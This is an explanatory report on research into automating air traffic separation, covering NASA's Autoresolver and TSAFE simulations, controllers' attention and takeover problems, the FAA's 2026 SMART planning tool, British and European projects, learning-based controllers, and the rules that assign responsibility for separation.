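Starting in 2007, NASA's Ames Research Center ran simulations to test how controllers and a ground system should divide the work. Participants handled traffic at up to three times current levels, and the researchers varied how much of the job the computer did. In heavy traffic, participants lost separation far less often when the Autoresolver helped them. The results also suggest that they could not have taken over in traffic that heavy if the Autoresolver had failed.

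### Resolving conflicts with and without the Autoresolver

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes the first human-in-the-loop trial of the Autoresolver. Nine people took part in the summer of 2007: four retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four recent aviation graduates who flew light aircraft, and one student preparing for controller training.

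Each participant worked alone on two combined sectors from the Kansas City and Indianapolis centres, with about 30 aircraft at a time at the current traffic level, 60 at double and 90 at triple. Homola made the number of conflicts grow with the square of the traffic, so a 30-minute run had about 8 conflicts at the current level, about 32 at double, and 61 or 73 at triple.

In the manual runs, participants designed each solution themselves with a tool for planning trial routes. In the interactive runs, they could also ask the Autoresolver for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. In the automatic runs, the Autoresolver sent its solutions to the aircraft and nobody intervened.

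| Traffic | Who resolved conflicts | Losses of separation per run | Average workload (1 to 7) | Average delay per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Person | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0 seconds |
| | Person with Autoresolver | 0.06 | 1.0 | 7 seconds |
| | Autoresolver alone | 0 | – | 16 seconds |
| Double | Person | 1.8 | 2.6 | 70 seconds |
| | Person with Autoresolver | 0.6 | 2.1 | 35 seconds |
| | Autoresolver alone | 1.0 | – | 47 seconds |
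| Triple | Person | 28.2 | 5.1 | 81 seconds |
| | Person with Autoresolver | 4.1 | 2.9 | 37 seconds |
| | Autoresolver alone | 3.5 | – | 45 seconds |

At triple traffic, participants working manually lost separation almost once a minute. Afterwards they rated their peak workload at an average of 6.9 out of 7, compared with 4.9 when they had the Autoresolver. Participants abandoned four manual runs at triple traffic, including both runs by one of the retired controllers. The averages for losses of separation and delay therefore exclude that controller, which probably makes the manual results look slightly better than they were.

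The safety benefit was statistically significant at both double and triple traffic. The difference in delay between the manual and interactive runs was not significant at any single traffic level, because participants varied widely. The measured manual delay at current traffic is also too low, because some participants had started giving aircraft shortcuts unrelated to conflicts.

The experiment made the job much easier than real control. The computer detected conflicts with perfect accuracy, dimmed the aircraft that were not involved, and sent instructions by data link. Participants had no handoffs or radio calls to handle. In an earlier simulation at the same laboratory, where people did many of a controller's normal tasks, average workload at current traffic levels was nearly 4 out of 7. A working controller would therefore probably reach the limit sooner than Homola's participants did.

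The Autoresolver stopped offering solutions when less than two minutes remained before a loss of separation, so the conflict disappeared from the participant's list. This made the results look worse, because a real controller would have kept trying to resolve it. More than half of the participants had also never worked as controllers. Neither factor is likely to explain 28 losses of separation in half an hour.

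The automatic runs were not safe enough for service either. Aircraft lost separation seven times in the Autoresolver's two runs at triple traffic, or about five times per 100 conflicts in the scenarios. TSAFE, which is meant to catch such cases, was not part of the experiment. The Autoresolver also worked with a restricted set of manoeuvres, trying turns before altitude changes and making no speed changes. With only two automatic runs at each traffic level, the small differences between the Autoresolver alone and a person using it could easily be due to chance.

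Homola also found that participants used the Autoresolver for 73 percent of their solutions at current traffic levels and 96 percent at triple those levels. They changed or rejected 9 percent of its suggestions at current traffic and 3 percent at triple. Yet they rated the suggestions less acceptable as traffic increased, with scores falling from 6.6 to 5.7 out of 7.

Homola suspects that people accepted more of the advice because they had no time to do otherwise. The pace supports this, since participants at triple traffic attempted about 109 solutions in 30 minutes, or one every 16 or 17 seconds. Nobody can check a proposed route against 89 other aircraft that quickly. Requiring a person to approve each solution would add little protection at this rate, because the person would probably approve a bad solution as readily as a good one.

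### Trials with storms and unusual events

Thomas Prevot's group at Ames ran further trials in 2009 at two and three times current traffic. The trials included off-nominal events (situations outside routine operation), such as conflicts that appeared only shortly before the loss of separation. These events matter because many plans for automation leave them to people.

Dwyer and Landry (2009), in *Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance Concepts*, drew on NASA's experiments to review the options for dividing the work. They report that controllers had great difficulty with emergencies and other unusual flights unless the computer suggested solutions. The controllers' comments implied that, even with suggestions, they could not tell whether a solution was correct. Dwyer and Landry therefore questioned whether a controller in that position was doing much good.

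They also cite work at Ames showing that controllers' ability to keep aircraft apart falls steeply above about 1.5 times current traffic. This fits Homola's results, in which controllers working manually rarely lost separation at current traffic levels but averaged nearly two losses per run when traffic doubled.

The next trial more closely resembled a working control room. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, by Prevot, Homola and colleagues, describes how 15 active and recently retired controllers and supervisors handled high levels of traffic over four afternoons in early 2010. Storms blocked parts of the airspace, and arrivals had times to meet. According to *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, the runs were long, and the automation was responsible for detecting and resolving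 conflicts. It alerted controllers when something exceptional needed their attention.

This trial exposed problems that Homola's simpler one could not. The automation had trouble with climbing and descending aircraft in complex streams of traffic. When controllers had to meet tight arrival schedules while storms were growing, more aircraft flew into storm cells. NASA changed the software and procedures and ran the same scenarios again.

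In another simulation, the Ames researchers compared arrangements that ranged from nearly current practice to nearly full automation. The most automated arrangement performed best overall. It handled twice the current peak traffic, and controllers rated it highly acceptable. But some losses of separation still occurred in the simulation.

The later trials are better evidence than the 2007 one that controllers can work beside a system that handles most conflicts. They are weaker evidence about how controllers would cope with a general failure of the automation, because dealing with one unusual flight while the computer separates the others is much easier than suddenly having to separate them all.

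### Terminal TSAFE on the controller's display

In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area*, Verma, Tang and colleagues (2013) tested the version of TSAFE for the airspace around airports. The eight controllers who took part had retired from the Southern California terminal facility less than two years earlier. Two teams of four each spent a week handling simulated traffic at Los Angeles, in sixteen runs of about 40 minutes. The scenarios would lead to losses of separation if nobody intervened. When controllers prevented these too early, the researchers worked with the people flying the simulated aircraft to create new conflicts.

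TSAFE showed the seconds left until the predicted loss of separation beside each aircraft's label, along with the call sign of the other aircraft. The text was yellow above 45 seconds and red below. The program could also suggest a change of altitude or speed. Controllers could choose whether to see alerts up to 45, 60, 90 or 120 seconds ahead, and most often chose 60. Some mistakenly thought that choosing 45 seconds guaranteed an alert 45 seconds before every loss of separation, but the setting only hid earlier alerts.

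Each controller saw an average of about eight alerts per run, including false ones, or roughly one every five minutes. When some pilots flew visual approaches, the program generated more alerts but hid nearly all of the extra ones. This kept the number of displayed alerts low, but it also removed a warning for cases where a pilot followed the wrong aircraft.

The closest measure of response time is how long the alerts stayed on the display. They lasted 61 seconds on average when all aircraft flew by instruments, and 44 seconds for the controller who also had visual approaches. These times include noticing the alert, radioing the pilot and waiting for the aircraft to move, so the controllers may have reacted much faster. But the alerts lasted about as long as the 60 seconds of warning the controllers preferred, which suggests a shorter warning would often have been too late.

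Controllers made only about two altitude entries per run, because TSAFE took most altitudes from the published routes. That is encouraging, since TSAFE needs the assigned altitudes to keep its rate of false alerts low.

Verma and colleagues mainly compared TSAFE with the Automated Terminal Proximity Alert, which the FAA had recently introduced. Both draw a cone on the display to show how much distance an aircraft must keep from the one ahead on final approach. TSAFE's cone appears 30 seconds before the aircraft lines up with the runway and gives no warning if the aircraft are safely separated by altitude. Controllers preferred most of TSAFE's features and found it easier to locate aircraft that might lose separation. Their workload ratings did not differ between the two tools.

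They also reported more confidence and trust in TSAFE's cones, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Verma and colleagues took the high ratings as a sign of over-reliance and advised caution in introducing the tool. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a questionnaire about attitudes, which does not show that anyone missed a conflict by trusting TSAFE too much.

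### Why a person who only watches cannot easily take over

A controller who separates aircraft keeps a mental picture of the traffic, including which aircraft are about to climb and which pairs will need attention. The controller builds much of that picture by making decisions. If a computer makes those decisions, the controller can look at the same display and understand much less of what is happening. Researchers call this being "out of the loop".

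The usual plan for automation is for a person to monitor the computer and take over when it fails. Dwyer and Landry conclude that this "would simply not work" for air traffic control at high densities. The FAA would have automated the task because people could not do it at that level of traffic, and if the automation failed, they would have to take over without warning. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, so the controller might not notice the failure at first. The workload would then jump from almost nothing to far more than one person can handle.

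Homola's manual runs give a rough idea of the best that could be expected from controllers taking over after a breakdown. His participants had been in charge from the start, so they had some chance to build a picture of the traffic. Conflict detection was working perfectly, and they had no other tasks. They still lost separation 28 times in a run at triple traffic. Controllers taking over after a breakdown would start without that picture, and possibly without the conflict detector.

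The same experiment suggests that taking over from the automation is much more realistic at current traffic densities. People working manually lost separation once in 16 runs, or eight hours of simulated traffic, while handling twice as many aircraft as controllers normally have in one sector. That rate would be far too high in service, but a person can manage the situation. The difficulty of taking over therefore comes largely from the extra capacity that automation was supposed to provide. If the FAA used the Autoresolver to reduce workload and kept traffic at current levels, controllers would at least have a chance of resuming manual control.

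Dwyer and Landry suggest several ways to give controllers a more useful role:

- The computer shows the controller each conflict with a proposed solution, and sends the solution itself if the controller has not acted by a set time. Dwyer and Landry say that NASA had tested this with substantial success.
- The controller sets limits for a whole sector, such as how many aircraft may enter, and lowers them when a storm approaches. This keeps the workload reasonable but could leave the controller knowing too little about individual aircraft to spot an error.
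- The controller looks for pairs that are not in conflict but would be in danger if something went wrong, and tells the computer to move them further apart.

Controllers already do the last of these. If one aircraft is climbing to an altitude 1,000 feet below another, a controller may put them on parallel courses in case the first fails to level off. The Autoresolver would detect no conflict. This role uses a skill that the program lacks, though if traffic tripled there could be too many such pairs for one person to follow.

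Dwyer and Landry suggested that if the ground system failed completely, onboard equipment could keep aircraft apart while traffic thinned enough for a controller to manage. But they considered airborne separation systems less mature than the ground automation, so the backup would have needed more development than the ground system.

### What happens to attention during 45 minutes of monitoring

A European experiment measured how attention changes when professional controllers have little to do. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) had 14 Italian controllers supervise simulated traffic based on Munich airport for 45 minutes. The automation guided the arrivals and resolved most problems, and the controllers were to step in only if aircraft were about to lose separation. Software estimated how alert the controllers were from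 brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp.

Each controller also worked a second scenario in which the computer checked this estimate every five minutes. If alertness had been low, the system gave some of the work back to the controller, who then had to issue clearances, resolve conflicts and answer occasional questions about the traffic. When alertness recovered, the automation took over again.

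Estimated alertness fell by 49.9 percent between the first and last five minutes under constant high automation, and by 21.4 percent when the system could give work back to the controllers. The software classed alertness as low for 60 percent of the time under constant high automation and 39 percent when the automation adapted. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adapted. This supports the brain measurements with a measure more directly related to the job.

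The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain. The researchers trained the software on a short session for each controller, treating the first five minutes as alert and the last five as inattentive, so it may have learned to recognise changes that come with time at the display, whatever their cause. But both scenarios lasted 45 minutes, so this cannot easily explain why the fall was smaller when controllers had work to do.

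Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test returning work to controllers at random times, so it is unclear whether the brain measurements were necessary. Giving controllers a regular share of the work might help just as much. The researchers also could not measure performance in the highly automated scenario, because the controllers had almost nothing to do. The experiment shows that attention declines during monitoring, but it does not show how many more conflicts a controller would miss or how long it would take to regain control.

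### Whether controllers would lose their skills

None of these experiments could measure loss of skill, because each participant spent at most a few days in the simulator. Skill would take much longer to decline than attention, which can lapse within a single shift.

In their 2008 paper on TSAFE, Erzberger and Heere argued that automating the response to rare, last-minute conflicts should not erode controllers' skills, because controllers would still do the routine work of separating aircraft. This is convincing for TSAFE used on its own as a backup. Controllers would still handle nearly every conflict, so they would have far more to do than Di Flumeri's participants. They already get little practice at last-minute rescues, so TSAFE would not take much away.

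The argument depends on those interventions staying rare, but Erzberger and Heere's own rules would let controllers leave conflicts to TSAFE without blame. Homola's participants used the Autoresolver for almost every solution at triple traffic, which suggests how much people may come to depend on such help when they are busy. If controllers left conflicts to TSAFE in the same way, they would lose practice at routine separation too.

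The argument also does not extend to the full Advanced Airspace Concept, where the Autoresolver would handle most routine conflicts too and controllers would get little routine practice at separating aircraft. Simulator training could preserve some of the skill, as it does for other rare emergencies, but it could not give a controller a current picture of the traffic or enable one person to manage 90 aircraft.

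### Who accepts the computer's advice

Ratings in the NASA trials were mostly favourable, but many of the participants were retired and none had to rely on the tools in their daily work. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 experts, mostly instructors, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with 10 students about to finish their training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

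The participants saw a genetic algorithm's solutions to conflicts. The algorithm generates many possible sets of routes and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. In one condition, the display showed only the chosen solution and the instructions needed to carry it out. In the other, it also showed a heatmap of the alternatives, with green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come too close to another aircraft.

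Students were much more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to improve their work much more. The heatmap slightly increased willingness to use the tool in both groups, and brain measurements indicated that it slightly lowered workload. Both heatmap results only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested several measures on 21 people, so either could be due to chance.

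In interviews, students generally liked the heatmap, but experts ended up preferring the plain solution. They worried that the coloured areas would clutter the display and hide important information. Participants thought the explanations would be more useful in training and planning, when there is time to study them. This fits Homola's experiment, where people at triple traffic had about 16 seconds for each solution and would have had little time to read an explanation as well.

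Experts also feared losing time and control, and said the program did not reproduce some of their methods, such as sharing the inconvenience among several flights. No display could fully resolve these objections. Experienced controllers could object to the Autoresolver for similar reasons, since it moves only one aircraft of each pair, though its advice might seem more familiar because many of its rules come from controllers.

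Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately people resolved the conflicts, so the experts' reluctance could reflect either good judgement or attachment to habit. Participants also worried about over-reliance and loss of skill. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the program's was different, so the people most willing to use the advice may also be the least able to tell when to reject it.

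## What entered service and what is being tried now

FAA and NASA documents contain no evidence that the Autoresolver or TSAFE has ever separated live traffic. Paielli and Bach still called TSAFE a research prototype in 2013. In 2022, Windhorst and colleagues tested their arrival system in simulation because they could not let it control real aircraft. A small local trial might be missing from the public record, but transferring responsibility for separation would have required new rules and controller training, which would have left public records.

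Some of the technology related to the two programs did enter service. A successor to Erzberger's arrival scheduling tool, the Traffic Management Advisor, still helps en route centres space arrivals. Controllers also have a tool that checks routes for conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, though it descends from the FAA's own AERA project, not the Autoresolver. In 2019 the FAA began sending en route clearances by data link, and pilots of suitably equipped aircraft can load a new route directly into the flight management computer. This is the link Erzberger was waiting for, but a controller still decides on each change of route or altitude.

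### Dynamic Weather Routes

The Autoresolver's method for routing aircraft around storms came closest to being used on live traffic. NASA used it in Dynamic Weather Routes, a tool that McNally and colleagues began testing with American Airlines in July 2012.

Airlines plan routes before departure, often with detours around storms that may have moved by the time the aircraft gets there. The tool searched for such outdated detours every 12 seconds among American's flights in Fort Worth Center's airspace. It drew a direct line from each aircraft to a waypoint further along its route. If flying that line would save at least five minutes, allowing for wind, the tool checked it against a storm forecast. When a storm was in the way, the tool added one or two temporary waypoints, as the Autoresolver does. It proposed the route if the saving was still large enough, and showed any traffic conflicts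 or crowded sectors along the way.

Airline staff reviewed each proposed route, a dispatcher passed it to the crew, and the pilot asked the controller for it in the usual way. Anyone in this chain, including the controller, could reject the route.

In the first month, the airline's staff found 45 percent of the routes they reviewed acceptable, some of them after changes. But McNally and colleagues estimated that only 12 flights received new clearances because of the tool, saving 67 minutes in total. Over about two years of testing, they credited it with saving about 3,290 minutes on 526 flights, or just over six minutes each. Some of those pilots would probably have asked for a shortcut anyway, so it is less certain how much of the total was due to the tool.

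The trial is good evidence that dispatchers, pilots and controllers will accept the route search's routes in real weather, but it provides almost no evidence about automated separation, because a controller checked each route before the aircraft flew it.

### Extensions that stayed in simulation

Erzberger also continued to work on full automation. Between 2014 and 2016, he and three colleagues, including Tasos Nikoleris and Paielli, extended the Autoresolver's approach to the airspace around airports. The terminal version of TSAFE only warns controllers, but this system was meant to do most of their work by scheduling landings, keeping aircraft apart and routing them around storms. It could change an aircraft's speed, path or altitude, or move an arrival to a different runway to reduce delay. They tested it in a fast-time simulation of arrivals and departures at Dallas-Fort Worth and nearby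 Love Field.

Paielli and Erzberger then worked on the problem that had most hurt the Autoresolver's performance in simulation, that aircraft did not fly exactly as predicted. They proposed that the ground system assign each aircraft a trajectory with tolerances. The aircraft would have to stay inside a small block of airspace that moved along the assigned path. If no two blocks ever came too close, the aircraft would stay separated as long as they kept to their blocks, even if the ground computers or the data link failed.

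Suppose two jets follow the same path at 450 knots, and each may be up to 1 mile ahead of or behind its assigned position. To guarantee 5 miles of separation, the assigned positions must be 7 miles apart, or 9 miles apart if the tolerance is 2 miles. Tighter tolerances save airspace but are harder to keep. A jet flying 2 percent too fast would use up a 1-mile tolerance in less than seven minutes, so it would need repeated speed corrections or a new trajectory.

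With this approach, the ground system would assign the point where a jet begins its descent instead of predicting it. Errors in that prediction caused the most problems for the Autoresolver. Aircraft would have to comply with the assigned path, and many would need more capable equipment to do so. Many flight management computers can aim to reach one waypoint at a set time, but holding a position within a mile throughout the flight is much more demanding. Engine failures and sudden storms would also force some aircraft out of their blocks, so the system would still need a backup like TSAFE.

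Air taxis offered another use for the Autoresolver. In 2018 Bosson and Lauderdale of NASA simulated a network of small electric aircraft flying between landing sites around Dallas and Fort Worth, with the Autoresolver managing both their schedules and their separation. Air taxis may suit the program better than airline traffic does. A 15-mile trip at 120 knots lasts seven and a half minutes, so the whole flight fits within the program's look-ahead time, and the program can solve many conflicts by holding an aircraft on the ground. New aircraft could also carry the necessary data link from the start. But this was again a simulation, and there was no large air taxi network to try the program on.

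### SMART, the FAA's new AI tool

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington. SMART plans the flow of traffic but does not separate aircraft, so it is not a successor to the Autoresolver or TSAFE.

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace to forecast where traffic will exceed what an airport or sector can handle. The FAA and the airlines can then agree on different routes or departure times, mostly before the aircraft leave. The software updates its forecasts during the day as conditions change.

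The FAA bought SMART from Air Space Intelligence, a company whose software airlines already used. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes SMART as an addition to a larger system that will supply the data for the agency's national Command Center. That larger system also estimates traffic from flight plans and live aircraft positions, and plans local detours around severe weather.

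#### Why "conflict" is a misleading word here

Officials have made SMART sound more like a tool for keeping aircraft separated than it is. In April, before the FAA had chosen a supplier, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said controllers would no longer be limited to seeing potential conflicts 15 minutes ahead. Travel Tomorrow quoted him as saying that a controller would get a notice and could slightly change one aircraft's path an hour and a half or two hours before the conflict.

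Predictions of a loss of separation are not accurate enough to be useful two hours ahead. A jet flying 2 percent faster than an expected 450 knots will be 18 miles from its predicted position by then, so the software could not usefully tell whether it would pass 4 miles or 14 miles from another jet.

Software can forecast two hours ahead that 25 aircraft will reach a sector that can take 15, which is a conflict between demand and capacity. When the FAA announced the contract, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, spoke more accurately of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. Spreading out the traffic should leave controllers with fewer pairs of aircraft to separate, but they will still have to separate the pairs that remain.

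The stated time scales vary for a similar reason. According to the contract announcement, the two systems find delays days, weeks or even months ahead, which is possible for delays caused by an overbooked schedule but not for those caused by a thunderstorm. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported at the launch that FAA staff would consider changes hours or days ahead. The first phase concentrated on same-day delays, according to *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026).

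#### Who acts on its advice

In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation throughout.

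This chain is much longer than the one Erzberger wanted to remove, but it works for SMART because no one has to act within seconds. A poor recommendation would probably waste time and fuel, and several people would have a chance to notice it before it took effect. It could still affect safety indirectly if it sent too many aircraft into one sector, since Homola's participants began to lose separation more often as traffic rose.

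#### The rollout and the first results

The FAA had planned to start cautiously. In June one of its advisers, Steve Fulton, promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The September launch covered the airspace around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November, seven weeks later, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres. (The usual count of 21 leaves out one facility.)

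By then, the FAA credited SMART with contributing to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, from fewer than four flights a day. The average saving is larger than in the American Airlines trial, but the reroutes involved a tiny share of the 44,000 flights the FAA handles daily. The figures are also the agency's own, and it is unclear what those flights would have done without SMART. At best, they suggest that the tool can find useful reroutes, but they don't show that it reduces delays across the country.

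#### What critics said

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told Daleo that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. Major airlines took part and largely supported the system, although some people in the industry doubted that it was ready. Leaving out the union repeats a risk from the 1990s, when controllers' objections contributed to the failure of the approach spacing tool. Controllers still have to handle the traffic SMART rearranges, but the risk is smaller this time because they do not have to work with its display minute by minute.

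In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 40 days before those 90 days would have ended, and Ryan noted that its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford partly reassured one sceptic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia.

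Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide, and some people suspected the new software. The Associated Press' *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reported that officials denied any link. The FAA said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If that is right, a fault in SMART could not have caused the failure directly, which is the advantage of keeping a planning tool separate from the systems controllers need.

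Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They asked for the data used to validate SMART and a plan for keeping traffic moving if it broke down, and they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. They complained that they had received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated" (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

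The critics have a stronger case about validation than about collisions. A flow-planning tool does not need the near-perfect reliability of a program that separates aircraft. But the FAA could still settle much of the dispute by publishing how often SMART's congestion forecasts were correct, how often managers rejected its advice, and whether delays fell compared with similar days.

### Project Bluebird in Britain

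Researchers who want a computer to do the tactical controller's job still work mostly in simulation. One of the largest efforts is Project Bluebird, which began in 2021 as a collaboration between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's en route traffic. They built a digital twin of British airspace, a simulator that reproduces real sectors and traffic and models the uncertainty in each aircraft's path. The researchers can run different control programs, which they call agents, on the same traffic.

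Mallard, the program that solves a conflict by moving both aircraft, runs in this simulator. It works on fixed routes like motorway lanes, so it only has to choose a lane and a level for each aircraft. It uses a library of controllers' strategies to search for a plan that is safe for all the aircraft in the sector. If a choice leaves no safe plan, it goes back and tries another.

Like the Autoresolver, Mallard proposes a manoeuvre and then tests it. The Autoresolver checks a path against only one prediction of the traffic, whereas Mallard checks each plan against several possible futures, with different winds, slow responses from pilots, or lost radio contact. This takes more computation, which the restriction to lanes and levels helps to limit.

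In early tests, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers who reviewed its decisions found them close to their own reasoning. Its designers have not given a failure rate. To compare Mallard with the Autoresolver, which left 4 to 6 percent of conflicts unresolved when aircraft flew imperfectly, researchers would need a failure rate from thousands of conflicts in realistic traffic.

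Bluebird also contributed a better way to test agents. In work published in 2026, Ben Carvell and colleagues put the project's agents through simulator exercises from the regulated course that trains new British controllers, and human instructors marked the results. An instructor can mark an agent down for faults that a count of resolved conflicts would miss, such as leaving one aircraft climbing towards another without the extra protection that controllers often add in case it fails to level off.

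Passing a basic course would be only a start for a program. Human trainees who pass go on to months of supervised work with live traffic. Examiners can also assume that a person who handles a few dozen exercises well has the ordinary human ability to cope with the next one, but they cannot assume this about a program.

### Sharing a sector at Maastricht

Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-western Germany. The centre has been developing automation called ARGOS that would detect conflicts, choose solutions and eventually send some of them by data link. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have worked with the centre on how to divide the traffic.

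Under one arrangement, the computer would handle the simple flights in a sector, such as jets cruising straight through with little traffic nearby, and the controller would handle the complicated ones. Erzberger instead planned to give his system every flight above a chosen altitude. Dividing the work by flight would let automation start with the easiest cases while controllers kept practising on the hardest. Controllers could also more plausibly take back the sector if traffic stayed near current levels.

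Sharing traffic between a controller and a computer is difficult because separation always involves two aircraft. If a simple flight comes into conflict with a complicated one, the controller and the computer have to coordinate which of them will act. Each also needs the other's planned instructions, or both may turn their aircraft into the same space. Public accounts of the Maastricht work concentrate on design and give no failure rate to compare with the Autoresolver's.

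### Controllers that learn

Machine learning can find manoeuvres without written rules for each type of conflict. In reinforcement learning, a neural network controls simulated aircraft over many runs, and the training software rewards it for keeping them apart and penalises losses of separation. In the 2020 system mentioned earlier for its comparison with the Autoresolver, each aircraft runs its own copy of the same network and repeatedly slows down, speeds up or holds its speed based on what nearby aircraft are doing. Its designers tested it on crowded crossing and merging routes in an open-source traffic simulator, with no human controller involved.

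A trained network responds almost at once and can handle interactions between many aircraft that a list of manoeuvres for one pair would miss. But it doesn't list the options it tried or explain why each one failed, and it may perform badly in traffic unlike its training data, even if it did well in training. The Autoresolver can also make mistakes in unfamiliar traffic, but an engineer can find the rule or prediction responsible and change it.

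Language models can at least produce explanations for their decisions. In 2024 Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun, of Delft University of Technology, connected language models to a traffic simulator. With no human in the loop, the model could request information about aircraft and conflicts, issue instructions and check the results. It could also search a library of lessons from earlier attempts for similar situations. The best version solved 119 of 120 conflict scenarios, each with up to four aircraft.

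That is an impressive result for a general-purpose model, but 120 scenarios are too few to measure a low failure rate. With one failure, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6 percent. The scenarios were also far smaller than a busy sector. The models tested are now more than two years old, though, and current ones are much more capable, so a repeat of the test would probably go better.

The written explanations also call for some caution, because a language model can generate a sensible reason that played little part in its choice. The Autoresolver's record of rejected paths is harder to read, but it shows how the program actually reached its decision.

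A neural network or language model could propose the manoeuvres while the Autoresolver's conflict detector still tested them, and the system could fall back on the ranked list if none of the model's proposals passed. This would keep most of the benefit of learning while limiting the damage from a strange proposal. It would not help with the Autoresolver's main weakness in simulation, because the detector would still rely on the same imperfect predictions.

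### Moving separation to the aircraft

A group led by NASA's Langley Research Center has proposed Digital Flight, in which software belonging to an aircraft's operator, rather than a ground controller, would keep the aircraft clear of other traffic. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an addition to the two existing ways of flying, in which pilots either keep clear of others by sight or fly by instruments under a controller's direction. The software could run on board, on the ground or in the cloud.

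The proposal mainly concerns new kinds of aircraft, such as drones, air taxis and pilotless cargo aircraft, where a small team might supervise a large fleet. Existing traffic management for small drones mostly plans flights in advance, in airspace with few other aircraft. "Detect and avoid" equipment uses sensors to prevent collisions at close range, but doesn't account for the other aircraft's planned route. Neither handles ordinary separation between these two stages, which is the work Erzberger gave to the Autoresolver and TSAFE.

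#### A separation distance for each operator

The central idea is a measure called Required Conflict Management Performance. A regulator would assess an operator's whole system and approve it for a minimum separation, in distance or time. Better systems would be approved for a smaller minimum. If a flight approved for 3 miles met one approved for 5, they would have to stay at least 5 miles apart. The usual standard for the airspace would apply near an aircraft under a controller's direction.

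The assessment would cover six linked systems:

- information services that describe the airspace and weather
- surveillance that locates other aircraft
- communication that shares each aircraft's intentions
- software that predicts paths and resolves conflicts
- a command link that carries the new path to the aircraft
- navigation that flies it accurately

This approach is sensible because a good resolver is little use with poor surveillance. It also has a problem that Thipphavong, a member of the Digital Flight research team, found in the ground-based design, where shared equipment caused most of the estimated risk. If many operators rely on the same satellite navigation or data service, a single fault could affect all their aircraft at once, however good their software is.

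Setting X requires connecting a system's performance to the risk of collision. Wing and colleagues describe this link only in general terms and give no error rate. They suggest starting with large separation distances, so that operators can collect evidence while aircraft are far enough apart to leave room for mistakes. This would solve part of the problem that held back the Autoresolver, which nobody could safely try on live traffic. But in randomly crossing traffic, doubling the required separation roughly doubles the number of conflicts, so the early systems would have more to resolve.

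The proposal would also make the operator accountable to the regulator for separation, much as a pilot flying by sight is now. According to Wing and colleagues, no regulation currently allows operators to rely on automation for this. People would still supervise the fleet and would have the same trouble staying attentive as controllers who only watch.

#### Air and ground compared

The most direct evidence on where to put the automation comes from matching simulations that Wing, Prevot and colleagues ran at two NASA centres in 2010. At Ames, controllers worked with automated separation on the ground, while at Langley, pilots separated their own aircraft using automation in the cockpit. Both groups faced the same scenarios, with much heavier traffic than usual.

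Where the researchers could compare putting the computer on the ground with putting it in the cockpit, they found no substantial difference in performance or in how acceptable people found the work. In both arrangements, the automation detected some conflicts too late for people to resolve them, and this sometimes compromised safety. Even with the computer in the cockpit, it was still necessary to know what the other aircraft was going to do.

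## Why controllers are still responsible for separation

The FAA apparently never made a formal decision to reject the Advanced Airspace Concept. It kept building a system in which controllers make the decisions, while the conditions Erzberger had counted on in 2004 came late or not at all. There is good evidence that data link was years behind schedule, that traffic did not double, and that old equipment took up money and attention. The influence of the law, the controllers' union and public distrust is harder to establish, because the plan never got far enough to test them.

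### Who the rules make responsible

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the basic international rules. Annex 11 to its founding treaty requires each air traffic control unit, such as an en route centre or a tower, to work out where aircraft are relative to one another and to issue clearances that prevent collisions. Because this duty falls on the unit as an organisation, the annex leaves open whether a person must make each decision.

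US federal regulations similarly define air traffic control as a service and a clearance as an authorisation from it. Individual controllers' duties appear mainly in the FAA's own rulebook, Order JO 7110.65, which requires controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts.

The FAA could probably transfer much of the responsibility for separation to software by rewriting its own orders, without a new treaty or an act of Congress. The new orders would have to state when a computer's instruction counts as a clearance, which aircraft the computer is responsible for, and when a controller must take over an aircraft from it. The FAA would also have to certify the software and retrain controllers and pilots.

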